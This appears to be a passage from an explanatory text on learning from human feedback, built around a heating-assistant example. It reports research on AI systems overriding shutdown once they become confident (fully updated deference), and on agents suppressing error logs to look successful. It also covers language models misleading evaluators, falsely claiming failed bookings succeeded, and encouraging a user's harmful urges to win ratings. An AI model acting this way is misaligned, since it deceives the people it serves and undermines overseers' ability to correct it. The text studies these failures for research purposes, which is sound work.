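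Schulze and Evans adapted a standard planner to simulate how it would use what it learned. With two options and more than 15 rounds, their planner came close to the best possible result, while the standard one rarely asked for an observation. On harder problems, a crude rule of requesting the first N observations of each action in each state sometimes did better. In the most difficult test, the rule scored 42.9 and the planner 32.9. A designer might reasonably start with the crude rule and have the assistant ask about each new boiler schedule the first five times it tries that schedule.

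They also point out that an agent wastes a query if it asks for a reward when it had no alternative action. If the boiler has broken down, the resident's opinion of the evening won't help the assistant choose between schedules.

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see the reward by accepting a penalty. Monitored Markov decision processes (monitored MDPs) drop this assumption. A separate process, the monitor, has its own states and determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor might be a sensor that covers half a room or a supervisor who goes home in the evening. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that the task stays the same when the supervisor leaves, because she would still give the same rewards if she were there.

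Some rewards may never be observable, and then no amount of experience can show which policy is best. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it hasn't observed. To keep this assumption from ending exploration too soon, it sets aside some episodes for trying to observe new rewards. In one test, the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, even when switched on. The algorithm still found the policy with the best worst-case outcome, though much more slowly.

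The monitor either reveals the true reward or hides it, so these models treat accuracy less realistically than HOP-POMDPs do. A heating assistant must account for both availability and accuracy, because the resident may be out, and may be wrong when she is home.

### Missing rewards are not zeros

Recording silence as zero can hide complaints, as well as erase what earlier praise taught a program. Suppose the resident never praises the heating and gives −1 when she is annoyed. Evenings when she couldn't answer then score 0, which is higher than many evenings when she could, and the assistant may learn to prefer schedules that leave her cold while she is too busy to complain.

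Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested the opposite case, in which most of the hidden feedback was favourable. A simulated robot tended eight plants on a grid. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant, and lost 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step it could also ask to be monitored, which revealed the reward but carried a penalty of 0.2. The best policy was to learn the job and then stop asking.

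The version that recorded missing rewards as zero asked to be monitored all the time. This makes sense when it was watering, because watering a dry plant appeared to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. A second version discarded the steps with missing rewards and eventually asked only when it watered. The third learned a reward model from the rewards it saw and used the model's predictions at every step. It soon stopped asking and performed best.

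The reward model made mistakes in another test, where the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. The robot correctly kept watering ordinary plants on the right, but it also watered the cacti there, incurring a penalty of 1 each time. It had never seen a cactus on the monitored side, so nothing had corrected its guess that cacti were like other plants.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then trained 500 reward models and chose a policy that did well according to the most pessimistic of a random sample of them. In a room with several unfamiliar kinds of plant, the policy based on a single reward model had watered one kind more than the others. The new policy watered that kind only about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants slightly more. A heating assistant could be similarly cautious when its reward models disagree, or it could treat the disagreement as a sign that it should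 ask.

### Language-model agents that can ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking questions helps language-model agents on long tasks. They removed one or two pieces of information from each task's instructions, ran agents on the altered tasks, and kept 285 of them. In some, the missing information was essential, and in others the agents could work it out. They then gave the agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions.

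On tool-use tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded on 42% of the altered tasks without asking questions and 74% with questions, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 39% to 71%. Both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked far more questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet. Another language model, acting as judge, found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included any questions. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures are more useful as an example of how to measure asking than as evidence about current agents.

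The average gain per question can be high even when the last few questions add little. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Sonnet about the user and measured its progress through each task's checkpoints. When the instructions described the user as very busy, Sonnet asked 124 questions in 300 runs and gained 16.7 points. With the original instructions, it asked 186 and gained 23.3, so the extra questions added about 0.11 points each. When the instructions said the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6, so the last 80 questions added only 0.03 points each. The designer should weigh these marginal gains against the burden of asking. Pu and colleagues leave accounting for the user's time to future work.

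A good question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of the LHAW tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the number of actions the agent usually needed. They reason that the value of a clarification can't exceed the part of the work that the agent can still change:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

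C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. On MCP-Atlas, agents that were missing part of the goal succeeded on 40% of tasks if they never received it, 78% if they received it 10% of the way through, and 50% if they received it 30% of the way through. By 70%, receiving it no longer helped. Information about which file or data source to use lost its value more slowly. In the heating example, asking whether the resident will be home at six is more useful at four than at half past five, because the radiators are slow to warm up.

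Gulati and colleagues' detailed results show that clarification after the midpoint of a task can still help, although their abstract claims it is always worse than none. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of code-repair tasks, agents that received missing goal information 90% of the way through succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% without it. Late information about constraints and inputs also helped on these tasks. The clearest harm was on MCP-Atlas, where agents succeeded 25% of the time with late information about inputs and 33% without it, but this result comes from only 28 combinations of task and model.

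In a separate test of 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let agents decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Sonnet in 23% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Sonnet's 50%. Sonnet asked less than GPT-5.2 but completed more of its sessions (11% against 3%). This doesn't show that asking less helped, because the models differ in many other ways.

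Both studies used simulated users, who answer at once, never tire of questions and always have the missing information. The measured gains are therefore probably higher than real users would provide, and they leave out the burden that questions place on users. SWE-bench Pro supplied 100 of the LHAW tasks and 18 of those in the timing study. Those results should be read alongside OpenAI's July 2026 audit of the benchmark, because an agent can ask the right question and still fail if a task's tests are faulty.

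Some researchers directly train models to decide when to ask. Grace Liu and colleagues' CaRT (2025) trains a model on pairs of nearly identical histories, one in which it has enough information to stop and one in which it doesn't. CollabLLM (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, simulates how a conversation might continue and rewards replies that help later on. Gulati and colleagues object that existing methods treat information as equally useful at any point in the task, although this seems less true of CollabLLM because it simulates later turns.

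### The burden over months

The heating assistant may need its user's help for years, while most research on repeated questions covers days or weeks. In experience-sampling studies, researchers prompt people several times a day to report what they are doing or feeling. Wrzus and Neubauer (2023) found in a meta-analysis of nearly 500 samples that participants answered 79% of prompts on average. A typical study sent six prompts a day for a week. These people had volunteered for a study that would soon end, and many were paid, so a reply rate of 60% could be optimistic for an unpaid resident who may be asked questions for years.

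A questionnaire's length may matter more than its frequency. Eisele and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 163 students to answer 30 or 60 questions at a time, three, six or nine times a day, for two weeks. Students found the longer questionnaire more burdensome and responded less often, but more frequent prompts had neither effect. This lends some support to single-question prompts, though a two-week study can't show whether people would tolerate nine a day for six months.

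Asking infrequently slows data collection. Hirsch and colleagues say comfort predictions usually require 60 to 200 votes. With two prompts a day and a 60% reply rate, the assistant would need between seven weeks and five and a half months to collect that many, and the winter may be over by then.

Interruptions also strain people in ways that a designer would miss by looking only at their finished work. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people who were interrupted finished their tasks faster and just as well, but reported more stress and frustration. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found that people minded interruptions less at natural breaks in a task. The assistant could therefore hold a question until the resident comes into the kitchen, if the answer will still be useful then.

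Answers can reveal more than the designer meant to collect. A "too cold" at three in the morning shows that the resident was awake, and a week of silence may show that she is away. The assistant can partly address this by updating its belief after each answer and then deleting the answer, but the designer then loses the records needed to check the report model.

If the resident gets tired of the prompts, she can turn them off, and the assistant then loses every later answer. Suppose each prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of making her do so, and the answers she would otherwise have given are worth 500 in total. Each prompt then carries an expected loss of 0.5, in addition to the 0.5 for the interruption. The assistant should now ask only when the chance that she is cold is between 22% and 42%, instead of between 13% and 60%.

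People can also keep a device but work around it. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people who lived with the Nest, a thermostat that learns from its users' adjustments. Participants liked it overall, but it often inferred the wrong intention from an adjustment, and some developed workarounds. An adjustment made to get round the software is a poor label, so bad inferences can spoil the data the designer needs to improve them.

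Talebirad and colleagues think the opposite can also happen. If an assistant proves useful, the user has a reason to report more and open more channels, which can make it more useful. Their logs cover only one user, who was an author of the paper and so had more reason than most people to persist.

### When further answers look worthless

An assistant that uses the value of information to decide when to ask will ask less as it learns. The resident wants this if the assistant's model is right, but the same calculation can give the assistant a reason to ignore her when she tries to stop it.

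Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with a plan whose value U to a person is uncertain. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait and let her decide. If she knows U and stops the plan exactly when U is negative, the gain from letting her decide is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

A person's decision whether to use the off switch gives the robot information about its plan. That information has positive value as long as the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad, so the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone.

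Suppose the assistant plans to preheat the house every morning. It estimates an 80% chance that the plan is worth 3 to the resident and a 20% chance that it is worth −5. The expected value is 1.4 if the assistant goes ahead and 2.4 if it lets her decide and she always chooses correctly. If she chooses wrongly 5% of the time, letting her decide is still worth 2.23. By spring the assistant is 99% sure that she likes preheating. Going ahead is now worth 2.92, but letting her decide is worth only 2.82, because her mistakes lose more value than her knowledge adds. She is as reliable as before, but an assistant that maximises expected value would now override her.

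An AI system that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to defer to people who know more about that goal. But by its own standards, it would do better to learn what they know and then act without deferring. Once it has accounted for all the evidence it expects to get, their attempts to stop it no longer give it a reason to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference.

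This does serious harm if the designers made a mistake in the model the system learns from. Suppose the heating assistant still has no variable for stuffiness, and the resident switches off the preheating because the bedroom air is stale. The most likely explanation within the assistant's model may be that she pressed the wrong button. The assistant can be uncertain about how much she values warmth and gas, but not about anything its model leaves out. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) constructed cases in which errors in the reward function that a system is learning remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

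One reply is that a system should stop deferring to a person when it knows better. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) shows that when a person makes mistakes, a robot that correctly infers her preferences can serve her better than one that follows every order. Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, argues in *Human Compatible* that designers should give such systems broad prior beliefs, so that they don't rule out the person's true preferences. This would help, but designers would have to cover possibilities they haven't thought of. Milli and colleagues also examined robots with the wrong model of what people care about, and concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience.

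Another reply is that people and their circumstances change, so the system never finishes learning. This holds for the resident's comfort. If she has a one-in-four chance of becoming cold in the next half hour, an assistant that is certain she is comfortable now will put the chance that she is cold at 25% by then, and asking will be worthwhile again. But the reply holds only for things the model allows to change. If her attitude to preheating is a fixed θ, as in the basic assistance game, the assistant can become more and more certain of it, rightly or wrongly.

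A designer can also make the system defer to people whatever it estimates. Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest of the model is wrong. For the boiler, this could be an ordinary switch that cuts the power. The objection therefore matters much less for a heating assistant than for a system that could prevent people from switching it off.

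The switch doesn't make the assistant keep asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help at a steady rate will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. They also show that an agent can ask less and less often if the helper's behaviour is simple enough to learn. A designer can't be sure that the assistant's model of the resident is good enough for it to ask less, so it would be sensible to add a few questions at random times each month. The designer has to require these questions because the assistant may calculate that they are worth nothing.

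## When the person cannot see what the agent sees

The resident can judge only what she knows about, however often the assistant asks. The designer chose to use her reports because she can feel the cold and the assistant can't. But the assistant can read the gas meter and the boiler's fault codes at three in the morning, while she is asleep. She therefore doesn't know some of the important facts that her reports were supposed to reveal.

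This problem appeared early in research on learning from human feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### Training on how things look

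Suppose the resident compares nights by looking at an app in the morning. An empty page can mean that the boiler was idle all night, which is worth 4 points to her. It can also mean that the boiler failed and the assistant didn't record the fault, which is worth −6. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the boiler was idle, she values an empty page at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2. She therefore overrates a night with an unrecorded fault by 8 points and underrates an idle night by 2.

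Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, build a general theory from this idea. The agent sees the full state, but the person sees only observations, such as the page in the app. From an observation o she forms a belief B(x | o), the probability she gives to each course of events x that might have produced it. She then compares observations by the Boltzmann rule, using the returns she expects under her belief instead of the actual ones. The training software assumes that she saw everything, so it mistakes her expectations for the true returns. It learns

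G_obs(x) = Σₓ′ B(x′ | O(x)) · G(x′)

G is the true return, and O(x) is what the person observes when x happens. J(π) is the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) is its average G_obs. The designer wants a high J, but training maximises J_obs, which measures how good the results look to the person.

Her overestimation error for a course of events is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and her underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). The unrecorded fault has an overestimation error of 8, and the night of rest has an underestimation error of 2. Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy does and compare the policy with the best one available:

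- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and a higher J_obs.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy and a lower J.

The first definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything. It follows a philosophical account that defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Overjustification is less obviously a fault, because it makes the person's view more accurate. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with her adviser and spends all of it proving that she worked hard, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

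Their main theorem applies when a learned policy looks best, but a different policy is actually best and looks worse. Compared with the best policy, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definitions, because for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation error, less underestimation error or both.

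The theorem assumes deterministic observations, meaning the same events always produce the same page in the app. Under that condition, standard training with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to an added constant. The theorem doesn't imply that training on partial views always goes wrong, and it doesn't quantify the damage when it does. The problem also arises only if the person's belief remains mismatched with the agent's behaviour. If she knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, because she could work out the policy's average result without observing anything. Lang and colleagues consider that scenario unrealistic. They also show that the problem affects methods that skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to people's choices.

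### The hidden error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. A successful CUDA installation is worth 10 points and a failed one −5. The agent can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes a hidden failure more than an ordinary one, so it carries an extra penalty r.

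The user judges the agent by the log. If the log covers the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure. Her suspicion, p_H, is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works half of the time and r = 1.

| After installing the drivers | True average return | How it looks at 50% suspicion | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
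|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Normal logging is the best choice, but at 50% suspicion the agent learns to suppress errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the average overestimation error is 1.5.

To find where the behaviour switches, compare how the two kinds of failure look. A visible failure leaves a return of 1 − 5 = −4. A log that contains nothing about CUDA looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). These are equal when

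p_H = 5 ÷ (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so honest logging scores better only if the user is very suspicious. If she minds hidden failures more, with r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%. The chance that the installation works doesn't affect the threshold, because suppressing errors makes a difference only when the installation fails. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated user's answers, the agents switched behaviour where the formula predicted.

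Making users more suspicious can cause a different failure. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and suspicion is 90%. The agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, so it looks worth −4.4 to users. An attempt with normal logging is worth −2.5, and users see it that way. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points compared with stopping.

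When the installation sometimes works, but less than a third of the time, standard training doesn't lead to the right action, however suspicious the user is. If an attempt with suppressed errors fails, it leaves the same log as stopping. If it succeeds, the log shows a success. On average, the attempt therefore looks better than stopping.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy package. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails, but the agent can turn on detailed logging, which the user finds annoying. The installation again works half of the time. If the user is 90% confident that an empty log means NumPy is installed, the agent learns not to install it, because an empty log already gets it most of the credit for a successful installation. If she is only 10% confident, the agent installs NumPy with detailed logging.

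### Taking her belief into account

Much of the trouble comes from software built on the false assumption that the person saw everything. If the designer knew her belief B, he could program the software to interpret her choices based on the events she thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the installation problem, all with r = 1.

| Task | Chance that it works | User's belief | Standard training learns to | Training that uses her belief learns to | Best action |
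|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% suspicion | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Install with normal logging |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% suspicion | Install with normal logging | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% trust | Stop | Install with default logging | Install with default logging |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% trust | Install with detailed logging | Install with default logging | Install with default logging |

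Standard training failed in all four cases, and training with the correct belief succeeded in three. Training with the correct belief failed in the first case because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's answers show only how she values the two kinds of success on average. If she considers them equally likely, rewards of 10 for each fit her answers perfectly, and so do 15 for success with errors suppressed and 5 for success with normal logging. An agent that learns the second pair will suppress errors, and further comparisons would not correct it.

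Lang and colleagues describe this gap with linear algebra. Treat B as a table with a row for each observation and a column for each course of events, so that multiplying it by the returns gives how good each observation looks. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero in each row, as +5 and −5 did above. Not every such change is possible, because returns have to come from adding up the rewards of individual states. Let Γ be the operation that does the adding, and im Γ the set of all returns it can produce. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of her belief, the software can determine the returns only up to an added constant and any member of

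ker B ∩ im Γ

which they call the ambiguity. In the NumPy example, the ambiguity contains only zero. The user's judgements of visible failures reveal what Python is worth by itself, and the software can then work out the value of NumPy from how she judges an empty log.

The table makes the method look a little better than it is. The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity as the first, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. The user was simulated, and the software received her exact choice probabilities and belief. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which some of the returns that fit the person's answers would lead to a worse policy than maximising J_obs. But they prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the learned returns.

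### Tests with human evaluators and newer models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a language model makes people worse at spotting its mistakes. The study used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small for the time. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. They could look at the story or run the code, so their view was limited mostly by time.

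Evaluators approved the models' work more often after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 47% to 70% when the reward model was trained on general user preferences, and from 41% to 65% when it was trained on judgements of similar answers. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented or selected evidence to support their answers, and wrote less readable programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write.

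Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged much of this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered. The reward model never saw the stories. They reran the version with general preferences, gave both models the full text, and used a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. So the missing text explains the poor accuracy better than it explains the hacking.

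They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and has led to misleading behavior in real products. In one sense, the flaw they found fits Lang and colleagues' theory, because a reward model without the story can reward only arguments that sound right. The original experiment is a fair illustration of training against a judge with a partial view, but poor evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect, since developers would normally supply the text.

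More recent tests have had mixed results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also substantially increased four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4% for unverified claims to about 10% for weasel words. These results support the worry about J_obs, though the tests measured misleading language, not whether anyone came to believe something false.

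*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that training on people's preferences had no consistent effect on how often models faked help. It compared six public models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, some trained on example answers and others on preferences. The models trained on preferences faked help slightly less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Faking here means answering a harmful request with something that only looks like help, which is different from hiding a failure from a user who wants the job done.

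The closest match to the installation example is *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), which studies whether models that get an answer wrong admit it, claim success, or finish without comment. It reports that admissions are unstable under reinforcement learning. In its main comparison, changing the training only for failures had no detectable effect on how often, on average, models falsely claimed success or finished without comment. An automatic detector classified the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 80 of 97 responses. The models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

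These studies make the failure plausible but don't show how common it is. A designer would learn more by testing her own system, with tasks whose true outcome she knows and evaluators who see only what users will see. If approval rises during training and accuracy doesn't, the system is probably learning to look good to the evaluators.

### When an assistant should show less

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that an assistant should sometimes show the person less than it could. They extend the assistance game to a world in which neither the person nor the assistant sees everything. The two still share one reward, so the assistant has no selfish reason to hide anything.

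In this game, an assistant can have a reason to reveal errors. Suppose it has to install CUDA on a computer where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she should do nothing, which is worth 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and averages 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. It gains only if she makes a good decision, whereas the agent in the earlier example gained from misleading her because her judgement was its reward.

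An action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward, but would have given the person more information. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why even a perfectly aligned assistant might interfere with observations.

An assistant may know something it can't tell the user directly. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. It can help by leaving out the incompatible versions. Each deletion on its own removes information, but if she knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies that avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather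 than by each action. The assistant also has no need to shorten the list if it can communicate freely with her, although in practice she has to spend time reading messages and may misunderstand them.

A more troubling reason for an assistant to interfere with what a user sees is to find out what she wants. Suppose she strongly prefers computers with a fast graphics processor but is choosing between two that lack one, so her choice can't reveal this preference. If the assistant makes one of them look as though it has a fast graphics processor, her choice reveals the preference, and the assistant can choose better for her later. This can be optimal for an assistant that shares her goals, but it leads her to make a decision based on false information. The assistant no longer has this reason to mislead her if they can communicate freely, so it is better to let the assistant ask.

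The assistant may also hide details because she makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The manual page gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better. With β = 1, she does slightly better with the summary, earning 3.93 on average compared with 3.86. After reading the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4 points more, and she chooses wrongly about 2% of the time. If she reads the manual instead, half the time she learns that the difference is only 1 point, and she then chooses wrongly 27% of the time.

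These numbers come from the Boltzmann rule's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues add that a long page is easier to misread, but the numbers don't depend on that. It would take an experiment to find out whether real users do better with summaries.

In their simulation, a person chooses one of five products. Each product has two attributes. She can see one, and the assistant may see the other. When the assistant had no information of its own, every product it hid made the result worse. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her.

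That last result shows how much depends on the assumption of shared goals. A heating app that hides preheating times the boiler can't meet is useful if its model of the resident is right. If the model is wrong, she will never see the time she would have picked. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a system could disclose when it interferes and let the user override it. Disclosure also matters in their theory, because they prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, although she will be less certain. The user in the installation example is misled because she misjudges how often the agent hides failures.

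### Recovering the missing information

Where possible, the simplest remedy is to let the person see more. The heating app could show the resident every fault code, along with the night's gas use when she judges that night. This stops working when there is too much to look at or she can't interpret it, as with a list of valve positions for every minute of the night.

The designer can instead model what she believes. Lang and colleagues' version requires a probability for every possible course of events, and nobody thinks about a night's heating in that way. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with features, such as warmth, gas used and faults. The true return of a course of events is

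G(x) = Σ (amount of each feature in x) × (how much she values it)

and her judgement has the same form, with the amounts she believes were there. If evaluators believe that the robot hand grasped the ball, the software can credit their approval to grasping, and stop rewarding the hand for being in front of the ball.

Ambiguity can remain here too. Suppose the resident assumes that every degree of warmth takes two units of gas. From her judgements, the software can learn only the value of a degree minus the cost of two units, so it can't tell how she would feel about a way to heat the house with less gas. If she sometimes sees the meter and learns that warmth and gas don't always go together, the software can learn the value of warmth and the cost of gas separately. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity of this kind remains.

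Nobody has a full list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré also ask when an approximate model will do. It has to be able to represent every set of values and judgements that the true model allows. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers can already translate some of these into concepts people recognise. So far the proposal is theoretical, and they present it as a starting point for experiments.

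Another approach mixes a few judgements based on a full view, which are harder to get, with many based on a partial view, which are easier to get. Lang and colleagues mention this as an alternative to modelling beliefs and cite work by Mallen and Belrose (2024) on finding the best balance, but they don't test it on their own examples. The result depends heavily on how the designer combines the judgements. In the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, a hidden failure looks worth −2 to somebody who sees only the log and −5 to somebody who sees everything, while an open failure is worth −4. If the software averages the judgements, the agent will keep hiding failures unless more than two-thirds of the judgements come from full views. The software would probably need far fewer full views if it treated them as correct and used them to learn how misleading an empty log is.

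The most ambitious remedy is to ask the AI what it knows. If the assistant has read the fault codes, the resident could ask it whether the boiler failed before she judges the night. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe the difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). If people train the AI to answer such questions by rewarding answers that seem right to them, it may learn to predict what they would believe instead of reporting what it knows. The two kinds of answer differ only when people are mistaken, and people can't grade those cases correctly. The AI may also represent the world in terms that don't match theirs, so somebody has to translate. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved.

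Researchers can also try to read the knowledge from the model directly. Wen and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier, to look for signs of flawed outputs in a model's internal activity. In earlier work, the same method had detected flaws deliberately trained into a model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the errors that arose from ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues' criticism may also apply to this result. If the model never received the relevant part of a story, it might not have known that its answer was wrong, and the probe would have had nothing to find.

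## When the agent can change the report

An assistant that hides a boiler fault gets a better report by limiting what the resident sees. It may also be able to change the report, or the process that produces it, without making the house any warmer. Researchers call this tampering. Like deceptive inflation, it doesn't require intent, because training reinforces whatever the assistant did before a good report, including altering the record.

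Suppose the heating assistant earns a point each time it records that the resident is comfortable. It could earn more points by changing her feelings or beliefs. The app could show 21 °C when the room is at 19 °C, or send her articles about the health benefits of cool bedrooms until she feels silly complaining. This kind of influence is hard to define precisely, because comfort is itself a feeling. If the assistant suggests a jumper and she warms up, her state really has improved. A false reading might also make her more comfortable for the evening, but she would object if she found out why.

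The assistant could also change the recorded answer. If it can write to its own log, it can delete her "too cold" presses or file them as accidents. She is still cold and has said so, but the training data doesn't show it. Ordinary access controls prevent much of this.

A third way to change the report is to choose whom, when or how to ask. Suppose the resident is comfortable on 90% of evenings after supper, when the oven has warmed the kitchen, and on 50% of mornings. If the assistant asks equally often at both times, it records 70% comfort. If it asks only after supper, it records 90% without adjusting the boiler. It could also ask her teenage son, who is never cold, or phrase the question as "You're comfortable, aren't you?" Every answer may be honest, so checking the answers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Waiting to ask until she comes into the kitchen interrupts her less,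 but it can also inflate the reported comfort because the kitchen is the warmest room in the house.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when its developer trains it to please its users. One model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and another played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The model in training was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had already had safety training and behaved well in most of the situations at the start.

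In each round, the software collected conversations with the model. It marked the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then adjusted the model to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. The next round began with the adjusted model. There were four kinds of task.

| Task | Situation | What the model learned to do |
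|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
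| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

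These behaviours influence the report in different ways. The false booking confirmation changes what the user believes. The one-sided advice changes what the user does, and so how she feels when she gives her next rating. The encouragement in the therapy task exploits the gap between approval and reflective benefit, and needn't change the user at all. Williams and colleagues call all of these behaviours "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person.

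At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, with users who rewarded sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

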